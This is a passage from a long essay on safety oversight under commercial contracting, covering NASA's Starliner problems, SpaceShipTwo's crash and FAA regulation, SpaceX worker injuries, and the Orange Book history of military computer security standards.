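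The history of the thrusters fits Vaughan's account closely. Tests before the 2019 flight showed that the thrusters might exceed their qualified temperature limits, and faults appeared on both uncrewed flights. NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem, and the investigators thought that this "mischaracterized" how serious the problem was. The fixed-price contract did not prevent the gradual acceptance of risk that Vaughan found in a cost-plus program.

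But normalization of deviance requires that people know about the deviation, and on Starliner they sometimes didn't. SpaceQ reports that the propulsion system had never had the required two-fault tolerance, the ability to work after any two failures, for the engine burn that brings the capsule home. The flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch. This looks more like a result of the hands-off approach than of normalization of deviance. NASA managers at Marshall had the O-ring data in 1986 and misjudged them, whereas on Starliner NASA sometimes didn't understand the vehicle well enough to make a judgment.

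Hart and colleagues' model suggests looking for a more deliberate choice, such as a Boeing manager skipping a test because the company would have to pay for it. The published findings describe inadequate testing and weak supervision, both of which would save money, but they don't establish that saving money was the motive. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to investigate further.

The two-provider goal also fits the model poorly, because the pressure came from the customer. NASA wanted Boeing to succeed so that it would not depend entirely on SpaceX. This was a reasonable safety goal, since a second vehicle protects the station if the first has to stop flying. But witnesses believed that the program's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". NASA conceded that the two-provider goal had influenced its engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after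 the flight.

The launch schedule made matters worse. During a five-year period before the crewed launch, the program was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months, or about two-thirds of the time. Boeing and NASA scheduled more than 30 launch attempts for the crewed flight. A series of short delays never gives a team time for long tests, because the launch always seems close. The investigators found that the schedule had left staff tired, damaged trust and restricted the work that could reduce risk.

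### Who had to prove what

Some interviewees felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe to bring the crew home, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The burden of proof matters most when data are scarce. If nobody can calculate the chance that a thruster will fail again, that uncertainty is a reason to wait when the default is to keep the crew off, but it weakens the objector's case when the default is to use the capsule.

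Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the Rogers Commission that he and his colleagues had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice. The Columbia board described engineers in the same position over the foam. Interviewees described similar pressure on Starliner. They said that strong personalities at NASA and Boeing presented data too optimistically, which some saw as lobbying, and one compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". People yelled in meetings, and because the meetings had no published agenda, staff attended all of them to avoid missing the decision on how the crew would return.

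The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had reached almost the opposite conclusion a year earlier. Its members attended flight readiness reviews, and in January 2025 they praised NASA for demanding proof that the return would be safe instead of "forcing dissenters to prove otherwise". They called the episode an example of safety culture and wrote that technical authority had an appropriate voice. They also wrote that senior leaders stayed closely involved, but the investigators later found that those leaders were not involved enough.

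Both accounts are probably partly true. The Panel saw formal reviews and a cautious final decision. The investigators spoke privately to people who had attended the daily meetings and who, by then, knew that the cautious side had been right. Still, it is worrying that an expert body looking for signs of poor safety culture could attend the reviews and miss this one. The IAEA's advisers, who proposed judging culture by visible signs, might have made the same mistake.

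Before the flight, the Panel had asked whether decisions about risk might shift to Boeing, and NASA's leaders assured it that everyone understood their responsibilities. During the flight, the Panel saw confusion between a Boeing-directed team that assessed the data and a NASA-led board that wanted more analysis. It was also unclear how a failure tolerance requirement for the crew module's thrusters had been waived, apparently without the data to justify it, and one of those thrusters failed on the way home.

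| | Challenger, 1986 | Columbia, 2003 | Starliner, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the design | NASA | NASA | Boeing |
| Main form of payment | Cost-plus | Cost-plus | Fixed price |
| Problem seen on earlier flights | Damaged O-rings | Shed foam | Failed thrusters |
| Pressure on schedule | Target of 24 flights a year | Space station deadline | Launch date within six months for 41 of 60 months |
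| Who had to prove their case | Engineers who doubted the launch | Engineers worried about the wing | Doubters, according to some staff |
| Decision | Launch | Do not pursue photographs | Return the capsule empty |

The last row shows the important difference, which the commercial arrangement helped produce. NASA could leave Starliner's crew on the station because SpaceX had another vehicle that could bring them back. Columbia's flight managers had no second type of spacecraft, and some doubted that anything could be done about a damaged wing. The two-provider policy encouraged NASA to put astronauts on Starliner too early, but it also gave them a safe way home.

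NASA was slow to acknowledge how serious the Starliner flight had been. Its most severe category, a Type A mishap, covers the loss of a Shuttle and any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage or an unexpected loss of controlled flight. Starliner's costs were about a hundred times the financial threshold. NASA declared no mishap at the time, partly out of concern for the program's reputation, and the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself. Critics of the Apollo 1 board had objected to the same practice in 1967. Isaacman reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap in February 2026 and accepted that NASA bore a considerable share of the responsibility.

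Boeing did not dispute the findings. In a statement, it thanked NASA, said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and had "driven significant cultural changes across the team", and called crew safety its highest priority. The statement gave no evidence of the cultural changes and did not address Isaacman's criticism of leadership.

### Why Crew Dragon turned out differently

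SpaceX worked under the same program and type of contract as Boeing, for $1.6 billion less, and has carried NASA's crews regularly since 2020, so the contract alone can't explain why Boeing's Starliner failed. Boeing also had stronger ties to NASA's earlier crewed programs, because in 1996 it bought the business that had built the Apollo capsule and the Shuttle orbiter. If safety culture passed down through corporate ownership, Boeing should have done better than SpaceX. However, most of the people who learned from Apollo 1 had retired by then, and SpaceX also hired NASA veterans, including the agency's former head of human spaceflight.

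Flight experience is a plausible explanation. SpaceX had flown an earlier version of Dragon to the station with cargo since 2012, so it could find and fix faults with no one aboard. Boeing went almost directly to flying a crew capsule. SpaceX's rockets also fly far more often, which gives its engineers more data. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel commended the company for telling NASA about anomalies on other customers' flights as well as NASA's own. However, Dragon's high flight rate is partly a result of its success, not only a cause. The Panel has also warned that SpaceX's pace could become a hazard.

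SpaceX makes much more of its vehicle itself than Boeing does. It designed and built Dragon's thrusters, while Boeing bought Starliner's from Aerojet Rocketdyne. The investigators blamed some of the gaps in qualification on Boeing's supervision of subcontractors. A company that designs both the thruster and the capsule around it should notice more easily that the thruster will overheat. But a Dragon still exploded on a test stand in April 2019 because oxidizer had leaked through a valve into the wrong line.

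Nobody was hurt in that explosion, because SpaceX was testing the capsule on the ground. The company then replaced the valves and in January 2020 flew a capsule off a rocket in mid-flight to test its escape system. Boeing relied on analysis to assess escape during that part of the flight. Before Starliner's first mission, Boeing had also tested its software in separate pieces, without a complete run from launch to docking. According to SpaceQ, the Panel later criticized Boeing's lack of a true "iron bird", a ground rig on which engineers run the real hardware and software together. Testing is probably the most direct explanation for the difference between the companies, but it doesn't explain why SpaceX tested more when both had to pay for their tests.

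NASA's engineers also questioned SpaceX harder than Boeing because SpaceX was less familiar. Steve Stich, who manages the Commercial Crew Program, told reporters in July 2020 that people naturally spend more time on a newer approach, and that NASA may not have given Boeing's more traditional one enough time. Boeing benefited from a reputation earned largely in earlier programs. In February 2026, Isaacman concluded that NASA should look equally carefully at every contractor, whatever its past success.

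Two companies are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. The differences also overlap, since a company that tests more will find more problems to discuss with NASA. The comparison does show that fixed-price development is neither always safe nor always unsafe. Fixed-price development seems to have made the result depend more on the company, and NASA was less able to correct the one that did badly.

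In 2024, one of Dragon's main parachutes opened late, and an upper stage malfunctioned during its disposal burn after launching a crew. The Panel is therefore more cautious about Dragon than the spacecraft's record might suggest.

### How much a clean record can prove

Dragon has carried people into orbit 21 times since May 2020, including seven flights that NASA did not buy. NASA (2026) announced that Crew-12 splashed down safely on October 8, 2026. Crew-13, which launched a week earlier, is still at the station. The other 20 flights are complete, and none lost its crew.

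Suppose that each flight has the same chance p of killing the crew and that flights are independent. The chance of n flights in a row without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that would make such a good record just 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 flights this gives about 14 percent, or 1 in 7. Nobody thinks Dragon is that dangerous, but the flight record alone can't rule it out.

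| Flights without a loss | 95% upper bound on risk per flight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | Dragon flights completed for NASA |
| 20 | 13.9% | All completed crewed Dragon flights |
| 24 | 11.7% | Shuttle flights before Challenger |
| 87 | 3.4% | Shuttle flights between Challenger and Columbia |
| 201 | 1.5% | Enough to show a lower risk than the Shuttle's average |
| 807 | 0.37% | Enough to show 1 in 270 |

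The Shuttle lost 2 of 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. A vehicle with the same loss rate would have a 74 percent chance of completing 20 flights without a loss. So Dragon's clean record is what we would expect if it were much safer than the Shuttle, but it would also be quite likely if Dragon were no safer. Before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle had a longer clean record than Dragon's, with 24 flights. NASA analysts later estimated that the risk of losing the vehicle on each early flight had been about 1 in 10, which would have given the Shuttle only an 8 percent chance of completing those 24 flights.

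It would take about 807 flights without a loss to show by flights alone that Dragon meets the 1-in-270 requirement. Dragon has averaged a little over three crewed flights a year since 2020, so this would take more than two centuries, and SpaceX plans to retire Dragon by 2030.

Starliner has not killed anyone either, so it also looks blameless in this calculation. The evidence against it came from its thrusters, its leaks and its missing fault tolerance. NASA therefore has to rely mainly on tests, close calls and engineering models to judge whether a capsule meets its requirement. Models can be badly wrong when people want a particular answer. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, found that NASA managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. A commercial company now produces much of the analysis,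 so NASA needs both the data and enough experienced engineers to find the mistakes.

### The Panel's later verdict and Starliner in late 2026

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was more critical in its next annual report, released on February 25, 2026. It concluded that NASA's failure to declare a mishap had confused staff about who was in charge and weakened the agency's ability to learn. The panel recommended that NASA make such declarations mandatory and prompt.

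More broadly, the Panel criticized fixed-price contracts for spacecraft that companies were still developing. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that the Panel found these contracts had affected both Starliner and Dragon, influencing how many engineers worked on a problem, how the companies verified their designs and how open they were. NASA remained responsible for the crew's safety, but the idea that it was buying a service discouraged it from acting on that responsibility.

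The Panel wanted NASA's contracts to give the agency enough technical insight and safety oversight for the risks it accepts, whatever the business model. It did not ask NASA to stop using commercial companies. This seems right, given that the Challenger and Columbia accidents happened under cost-plus contracts. The Panel objected to NASA's use of a fixed-price contract before the design had matured. A fixed price makes more sense after that point, because the buyer knows what to ask for and the company has fewer expensive surprises.

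Closer oversight requires staff, and NASA has been losing them. According to SpaceQ, the Panel warned that staff left in 2025 at a rate "not seen in years", after budget cuts, hiring freezes and incentives to retire. It expected the workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. The Panel also said that technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule, consistent standards across programs, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. NASA can keep its engineers independent and still fail on resources if too few of them understand hardware such as thruster valves. According to NASA, Isaacman responded by promising to review when the agency should build, buy or contract for a service.

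Starliner has not flown since the 2024 test. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Missions Cut After Botched Astronaut Flight* (2025) reports that NASA cut its planned missions from six to four in November 2025, with two more as options. In September 2026 NASA announced an uncrewed flight for December 2026 or January 2027 and said it would also pursue the two optional missions. According to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026), the uncrewed flight will test changes meant to reduce heat around the thrusters. Boeing has added thermal barriers and parts that carry heat away, and ground tests showed temperatures about 100°F lower. Boeing will not finish redesigning the valve until after that flight, and NASA does not expect to put astronauts aboard before 2028. Wall's *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* (2026) quotes NASA as saying it is uncertain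 when it will certify the capsule for crews.

This plan is more patient than the one NASA followed before 2024, and it puts a test flight between the repairs and the next crew. But the old pressure may return if SpaceX retires Dragon by 2030. In that case, Emily B expects NASA to rely on back-to-back Starliner flights for the rest of the station's life. NASA would then have no second American capsule to send if Starliner's thrusters failed again.

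## Private spaceflight without NASA as the customer

Because NASA was buying the Starliner flight, it could ask for test data and, in the end, refuse to bring its crew home in the capsule. When a company sells seats to private passengers, the US government has no contract to enforce. It only licenses the launch and the return to Earth, mainly to protect people on the ground.

### The learning period and informed consent

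In 2004 Congress gave the FAA authority over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, and in the same act barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. Lawmakers wanted to spare a new industry from early regulation. Congress has extended this moratorium, known as the learning period, several times. It now runs until January 1, 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*.

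| People at risk | Who sets the safety requirements | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Public on the ground | The FAA | A license that limits the risk to them |
| NASA astronauts | NASA, by contract | NASA's certification of the spacecraft |
| Private passengers | Mostly the company | A written warning, which they sign |
| Pilots and other crew | The company, and the FAA where their failure could hurt the public | Training and medical rules, and the same warning |
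| Launch-site workers | Workplace safety regulators | Inspections and fines |

The moratorium has exceptions. The FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice that has seriously injured or killed someone aboard, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. It may also regulate the crew, because a pilot who passes out could crash the vehicle into a town. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* lists requirements for life support, smoke detection and fire suppression, which also help passengers. A company must also show that its vehicle works in a test flight before it carries passengers.

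Passengers on private spaceflights rely largely on informed consent. The company has to tell them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, describe the known hazards, warn that there may be unknown ones, and give them the vehicle's safety record. They can ask questions before they sign. Passengers and companies also waive claims against each other, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* explains. These waivers remove much of the incentive that, according to Shavell, liability would give companies to protect passengers. Reputation still gives them a reason to be careful, since a fatal accident would scare off customers and might lead to regulation.

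Informed consent has a more basic weakness, which is that a company can disclose only the hazards it has found.

### SpaceShipTwo

Scaled Composites, a California aircraft company, built SpaceShipTwo for Virgin Galactic, which planned to take tourists on short trips to space. A carrier aircraft released the vehicle at about 46,000 feet, and a rocket motor drove it almost straight up. To slow and steady it on the return, the pilots would raise its twin tail booms to 60 degrees, a position called the feather. Locks held the booms down during the climb.

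On October 31, 2014, during the fourth powered test flight, copilot Michael Alsbury unlocked the feather just after SpaceShipTwo passed Mach 0.8, instead of at Mach 1.4 as the flight plan called for. Close to the speed of sound, the forces on the tail were too strong for the actuators to hold the feather down. It opened, and the vehicle broke apart about 13 seconds after its release. Alsbury died. The pilot, Peter Siebold, fell clear and parachuted to the ground with serious injuries.

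A jammed feather lock would be fatal on the way down, so the crew had to unlock the feather while the motor was firing and they could still abort. If it was still locked at Mach 1.8, they were to shut off the motor. Alsbury was working from memory and had not felt the vibration of powered flight for 18 months. Investigators thought he might have been anxious to avoid an abort, but nobody knows why he moved the lever early.

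The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, focused more on why one early movement could destroy the vehicle. Its report, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*, gives the probable cause as Scaled's failure to consider and protect against the possibility that a single human error could be catastrophic. According to The Space Review's *A failure of foresight and oversight*, which draws on the investigators' interviews, Scaled's engineers knew that the feather would wreck the vehicle if it opened near the speed of sound, but they never imagined that a pilot would unlock it too soon. Shortly before the flight, Scaled and Virgin Galactic held a four-hour meeting to ask what else they might have missed. They talked about the feather locks "quite a bit" but did not raise the possibility that a pilot might unlock them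 early.

Terry Hardy, a consultant to the FAA's commercial space office, doubted Scaled's method. The company calculated the probability of each failure, and if it was low enough, the company could skip documenting how it would deal with that failure. Hardy thought such probabilities should never be used alone for a vehicle with so little flight history. He told FAA staff that the analysis did not cover every possible failure, but he did not know what the agency did with his warning.

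The FAA's rules for experimental permits required Scaled to identify hazards from human error, and Scaled had not done so. In July 2013 the FAA waived the requirement, although Scaled had never asked for a waiver. According to one employee, the agency's lawyers treated an application that fell short as an implicit request for one, and the technical staff disagreed. The FAA justified the waiver by citing the pilots' training, the gradual test program, the chase planes, the second pilot and the remote desert location.

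FAA managers also screened their staff's questions for Scaled and deleted those that did not directly concern public safety. One employee told investigators that the answers came back "so washed out" that they no longer addressed the original question, SpaceNews reported. By law the office had 120 days to review an application. It could pause the review period if it needed more information, but it never did so for Scaled. One evaluator described "a lot of pressure, political pressure" to issue permits even when staff were uncomfortable with an application. The NTSB did not establish a source for any political pressure, and industry officials said they had seen none. Pressure from the deadline is better documented, and the NTSB's chairman said the office was proud of never having missed one.

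Nobody on the ground was hurt, although a piece of the wreckage landed near a high school about 50 kilometers away. The FAA judges flights mainly by whether they protect the public, and by that measure this flight was acceptable.

Scaled did not do human error analysis, a standard practice in which engineers ask what would happen if the crew performed each action too early, too late or not at all. NASA already required this analysis for its own crewed spacecraft, along with a design that could survive at least one inadvertent crew action. A NASA contract would have required Scaled to do the analysis. The permit regulations also covered human error, but the FAA waived those requirements. Contract requirements can be waived too, as happened with Starliner's crew module thrusters.

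The FAA already had a rule it could have enforced, so the moratorium isn't solely to blame. But the moratorium probably encouraged managers to view their job narrowly. When an office is barred from regulating to protect the people aboard, a question about the copilot's lever can easily seem outside its authority.

Virgin Galactic later fitted a device that stops pilots from unlocking the feather too early, as Malik (2015) reported in *Deadly SpaceShipTwo Crash Caused by Co-Pilot Error*. The FAA's space office set up a formal safety management system. Alsbury's death met the conditions for an exception to the moratorium, so the FAA could have written a binding rule for the whole industry, but it did not write one and the NTSB had not recommended one.

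### Voluntary standards since 2004

Congress hoped that companies would use the learning period to agree on their own standards. The FAA gave them a starting point with its nonbinding *Recommended Practices for Human Space Flight Occupant Safety* (2014), published two months before the SpaceShipTwo accident. In 2015 Congress told the FAA to help the industry develop voluntary standards and to report on progress every 30 months. When the FAA revised its recommended practices in 2023, it added lessons from NASA's commercial crew program, which gave other companies a written record of some of what NASA had learned but did not require them to follow it.

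Reviews in 2023 and 2024 found limited progress on human safety standards. RAND, a research organization hired by the FAA to make an independent assessment, reported in 2023 that "significant work remains to be done" and that Congress should let the learning period, its moratorium on regulation, expire. RAND found no sign that the moratorium had helped companies develop standards. The FAA's own 2023 report called progress "not as advanced as expected" and suggested that the lack of regulation might be one reason. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the development of the standards as slow.

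The Human Space Flight Occupant Safety Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, a group of industry representatives and other experts whom the FAA had asked for advice, disagreed. In April 2025 it found no "urgent need for a new safety framework". It argued that the pace of work on standards matched the "minimal growth of the industry" and that companies were still learning a great deal.

The committee has a point about design. Virgin Galactic flew a winged rocket plane, Blue Origin a capsule on a small reusable booster, and SpaceX an orbital capsule, so a detailed standard for one vehicle might be useless for the others. But all three companies can analyze human error, report close calls and have independent engineers review a hazard analysis, so differences in design don't explain why standards for these practices should take 20 years. The claim of minimal growth also looks doubtful, since the GAO's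 *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024) counted one commercial operation with people aboard in 2020 and 12 in 2023.

The companies have an obvious interest in delaying regulation, but they may still be right. A SpaceX executive argued that premature rules could freeze designs before engineers had found safer ones. Operators also doubted that the FAA had enough staff, and the GAO confirmed that the FAA's space office was struggling to hire. Nobody has agreed on what would make the industry ready for regulation. The FAA published readiness indicators in 2017 without setting any thresholds, and RAND concluded that the indicators could not support a scientifically valid assessment. The Commercial Space Transportation Advisory Committee (COMSTAC), the industry panel that advised the FAA, wanted to wait until flights were routine, which it said "could take decades".

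COMSTAC described the industry's use of published safety standards as "minimal". In May 2023 a COMSTAC working group proposed measuring how far companies follow voluntary standards (COMSTAC, 2023). This would be useful, since a published standard doesn't improve safety if nobody follows it. Companies also hesitate to share accident data with competitors. Airlines have legal protection for safety information they volunteer to the government, but space companies have no equivalent. After the SpaceShipTwo crash, the NTSB recommended a shared database of mishaps, which would need protections like those that made NASA's reporting system for pilots work.

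The FAA has since lost its main forum for discussing these issues. In 2025 the Department of Transportation dismissed the members of several advisory committees, including COMSTAC. NOTUS reported that the department had promised to re-form the committees quickly, but the FAA terminated COMSTAC that year and, as of November 2026, had no formal body for taking the industry's advice. COMSTAC had mostly argued against regulation, so the FAA might find it easier to write new rules without it, but will also have more trouble getting them right. Even if Congress lets the learning period end, the FAA can't begin proposing passenger safety rules until 2028.

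### Why launch-range rules survived

Rules to protect the public from rockets are much older than the commercial industry. The US Air Force ran launch ranges at Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California, where safety officers tracked each rocket and could destroy one that strayed toward a populated area. These officers did not answer to the people who wanted the launch to succeed, so they had much the same independence that the Columbia board later wanted for NASA's engineers. Private companies that launched from these ranges had to follow the ranges' rules. The FAA then wrote many of the same requirements into its licenses.

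Since March 2026 the FAA has done all its licensing under a regulation called Part 450, which replaced four older rules. It took effect in March 2021, and companies with older licenses had until March 9, 2026, to switch. The FAA (2026) announced that SpaceX, Blue Origin, Rocket Lab and United Launch Alliance were among those that did. Part 450 mostly specifies the safety result companies must achieve and gives them more choice over how to achieve it. For example, expected casualties among the public may not exceed 0.0001 per launch, an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches, but the FAA sets no such limit for the people aboard.

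Consent is part of the explanation, since passengers can sign a form accepting the risk but people living near the flight path haven't agreed to it. Perrow's observation about who gets hurt also applies, because a rocket that hit a town would cause trouble for politicians as well as for the company. The government also has money at stake, because it owns the main launch ranges and, under a 1972 treaty, the United States is liable for damage abroad from rockets launched from its territory, whoever built them.

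Public safety is easier to write into a general rule than crew safety. A range officer can protect a town by destroying an off-course rocket without knowing what went wrong, but protecting the crew requires understanding the valves, software and controls of the particular vehicle. NASA had that knowledge, but it kept its requirements for protecting astronauts in program documents and contracts, which bind only the companies that sell to NASA.

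Private passengers on SpaceX's Dragon benefit from NASA's certification because they fly in the same type of capsule. But the certification covers the hardware better than it covers what people do with it. In September 2024 Isaacman, who later became NASA's administrator, made the first private spacewalk, from a Dragon. The FAA could not regulate the spacewalk's safety because its authority covers launch and reentry but not activity in orbit.

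The public-safety rules are now changing too. In October 2026, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* outlined proposals to combine three required safety analyses into one submission and drop others that the department considers duplicative. A month later, the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* added a proposal to let operators switch their abort capability on and off during flight, and announced a larger overhaul for 2027. The department says safety standards will stay the same. That may be true, since some of the paperwork could well be redundant, but the FAA also has a legal duty to promote the commercial space industry. Congress removed the FAA's similar duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a high-profile crash.

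### The passenger record

No passenger or government astronaut had died on a US commercial spaceflight as of November 2026. The Congressional Research Service counted 51 licensed or permitted flights with people aboard by May 2025. Only one of the 36 suborbital flights, SpaceShipTwo's last, ended in catastrophic failure, a rate of 2.8 percent. Because there were so few flights, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 8, based on the kind of calculation used for Dragon.

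Close calls are more informative. In September 2022, the booster of a New Shepard, the rocket Blue Origin uses to carry passengers, failed about a minute after launch. Nobody was aboard, and the escape system pulled the capsule away safely. The flight is good evidence that the booster can fail and that the escape system can work when it does.

### Injuries to launch workers

Launch companies have killed more people on the ground than in flight. In July 2007, an explosion killed three Scaled Composites employees during a test for SpaceShipTwo's rocket motor. In June 2014, a SpaceX worker in McGregor, Texas, sat on a truckload of foam insulation to hold it down because the crew had no straps. The wind blew him off, and he died of a head injury.

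Taylor (2023) revealed that death in an investigation for Reuters, documenting at least 600 injuries at SpaceX since 2014, including crushed hands, amputations and a fractured skull. Federal law requires companies to report their injuries each year to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), but SpaceX sites had failed to do so for most years since 2016. Taylor found no penalty for these failures. Fines after accidents were typically between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

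SpaceX's highest injury rates come from its site near Brownsville, Texas, now called Starbase, where it builds and launches its Starship rocket. In 2022 the company reported 4.8 injuries per 100 workers there, against a space-industry average of 0.8. The rate rose to 5.9 in 2023, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Injury rates for Musk's SpaceX exceed industry average for second year* (2024), and fell to about 4.3 in 2024. In 2025 it was still more than five times the national average for comparable factories, according to the Texas Observer's *Worker’s Death at SpaceX Factory Followed Hundreds of Injuries in Recent Years*. In May 2026 a contractor's employee fell about 50 feet and died, the first worker killed at the site.

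Some of this gap may come from the type of work, because Starbase combines a factory, a launch site and heavy construction. Private ownership can't explain the gap, since Blue Origin and United Launch Alliance are also private and each reported about 1.1 injuries per 100 workers in 2024. The injury rate at SpaceX's plant in Redmond, Washington, matched the industry average in 2022.

Production pressure is a likelier cause. In January 2022 a part flew off an engine during a pressure test in Hawthorne, California, and left a technician, Francisco Cabada, in a coma. Former employees told Taylor that managers had cut back testing of individual parts to meet Elon Musk's demands for faster progress, and had rejected a new training program because it would cause delay. Two of them said the company knew the part was flawed and had redesigned it, but went ahead before the replacement was ready. SpaceX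 told California regulators that it had tested the part amply and could not reasonably have foreseen the failure. If the employees are right, managers knowingly accepted risk to save time, and so were more like Hart and colleagues' contractor than Vaughan's engineers.

SpaceX flies Dragon with great care, and NASA examines the spacecraft closely because its own astronauts ride in it. Worker injuries are a poor guide to the safety of a spacecraft, but the contrast with SpaceX's injury record suggests that the company is most careful where a demanding customer is checking. NASA told Reuters that it could enforce contract provisions requiring SpaceX to have a "robust and effective safety program and culture", but declined to comment on the company's injury record.

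## Computing: the archival record of military security standards in the commercial market

The US military was once as demanding a customer for computers as NASA is for Dragon, and from the 1940s onward it was the world's most important buyer of them (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). In the 1970s and 1980s it tried to get commercial companies to build its security standards into products for everyone. Computer security differs from spacecraft safety because the danger comes from people who deliberately look for flaws. But the documents cover the whole attempt, from the first classified study to the sales figures, and show which practices companies kept.

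### Sharing a computer among people with different clearances

Early computers ran one user's program at a time, so an agency could protect its secrets by locking the machine in a vault. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. This made much better use of expensive hardware, but it put everyone's programs and data in the same memory, and military users did not all have the same clearance. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly flew unclassified missions but occasionally had to classify one. It wanted to plan both kinds on a single machine while uncleared users were logged in.

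In 1967 the Defense Department set up a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND. The task force concluded in a classified 1970 report that no existing technology could protect secrets on a computer open to uncleared users, and that ordinary commercial software would not help. Steven Lipner writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that this amounted to telling the airlift command it could not have what it needed. Lipner worked on the problem in the early 1970s at MITRE, a government-funded research center.

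In 1972 Major Roger Schell of the Air Force commissioned a second panel, led by James Anderson, a consultant. The panel reported that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to break into an existing system. It estimated that doing without secure shared computers cost $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research program.

The panel's main idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or a device. It has to be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for engineers to analyze completely. Schell called the working version a security kernel, a small core that would hold all the security functions so that mistakes in the rest of the operating system could not expose secrets. One demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions.

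The kernel also needed rules to enforce. Most computers use discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who else may see it. Military secrecy is mandatory, since an officer may not show a top-secret file to an uncleared colleague, however trustworthy. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE turned the mandatory rules into mathematics. In simplified form, every user or program s and every file o has a level, from unclassified to top secret, and:

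- s may read o only if level(s) ≥ level(o), or "no read up";
- s may write to o only if level(o) ≥ level(s), or "no write down".

The ban on writing data down to a lower classification level protects against Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly doing harm. Without the ban, a Trojan horse run by a general could copy a top-secret file into an unclassified one. The ban blocks the copy even if nobody has noticed that the program is harmful.

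Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts out secure and changes only in ways that obey the rules will stay secure. An evaluator would then have to check only that the kernel followed the rules, without trying to think of every possible attack. This is appealing because engineers can overlook a possibility, as Scaled Composites' engineers did when they failed to anticipate the mistake that led to the loss of SpaceShipTwo.

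### From commissioning secure systems to grading commercial ones

Schell expected the government to order such systems, much as NASA ordered the Shuttle. He arranged for Honeywell, a computer maker, to help rebuild the Multics time-sharing system around a kernel. Some senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the Air Force never fully supported the funding. The project collapsed in 1976. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, later paid for several other secure operating systems, but the government contractors that built them had little connection to the companies selling ordinary computers.

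Stephen Walker, who had managed ARPA's security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. There he led a change of strategy, under which the department would publish security criteria and grade the products that companies already sold. He wanted firms to treat security as "part of their normal product", available to any customer. Lipner could not establish exactly why Walker changed course. Vendors disliked this plan less than they disliked building to government specifications. Companies took over design, while the state continued to provide assurance, meaning independent evidence that a system is secure.

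Walker wanted to put the evaluators in a civilian agency. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the president. The evaluation center opened inside the NSA in 1981.

### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the center published its criteria, known as the Orange Book. The table uses the class definitions in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991) and Lipner's counts of completed evaluations.

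| Class | What it required | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, records of security-relevant events, tighter control over access | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security model, a carefully structured design, and attention to covert channels | 6 |
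| B3 | A full reference monitor, small enough to analyze and stripped of unnecessary code | 5 |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with formal proof applied to the design | 4 |

A covert channel leaks information through something that was never meant to carry messages. For example, a program with access to secrets can keep opening and closing an unclassified file. Another program repeatedly tries to write to the file and reads the pattern of successes and failures as ones and zeros.

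Formal proof, or formal verification, means showing mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case, whereas a test covers only some cases. Even A1 required this only for the design, and nobody had to prove that the code matched it. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who built automated theorem provers, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended it, arguing that finding design flaws brought the biggest gains and that a vendor would be several versions ahead by the time anyone had proved the whole system.

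The center's staff expected companies to start at C2 and move up. They called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels" and assumed the important work would happen at B2 and above.

### RACF and the experience of evaluation

IBM sold a program called RACF that controlled who could use the files on its mainframes. A 1982 draft of the criteria named RACF as an example of a C2 product, but when the center finished evaluating it in 1984, it received the lower rating of C1.

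The surviving documents do not give the reason. According to Lipner, people at the time blamed object reuse. When a computer gives a new file the storage space of a deleted one, the new file's owner may be able to read the old contents. IBM's engineers thought that preventing this would slow the machine too much. A competing product, ACF2, did prevent it and received C2 at about the same time, so the requirement was achievable and IBM had decided that meeting it wasn't worth the slowdown.

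The lower grade does not seem to have hurt IBM much. RACF was still one of the leading products of its kind in 1990. A National Research Council committee reported in *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* (1991) that the lack of rated products had not noticeably reduced vendors' sales.

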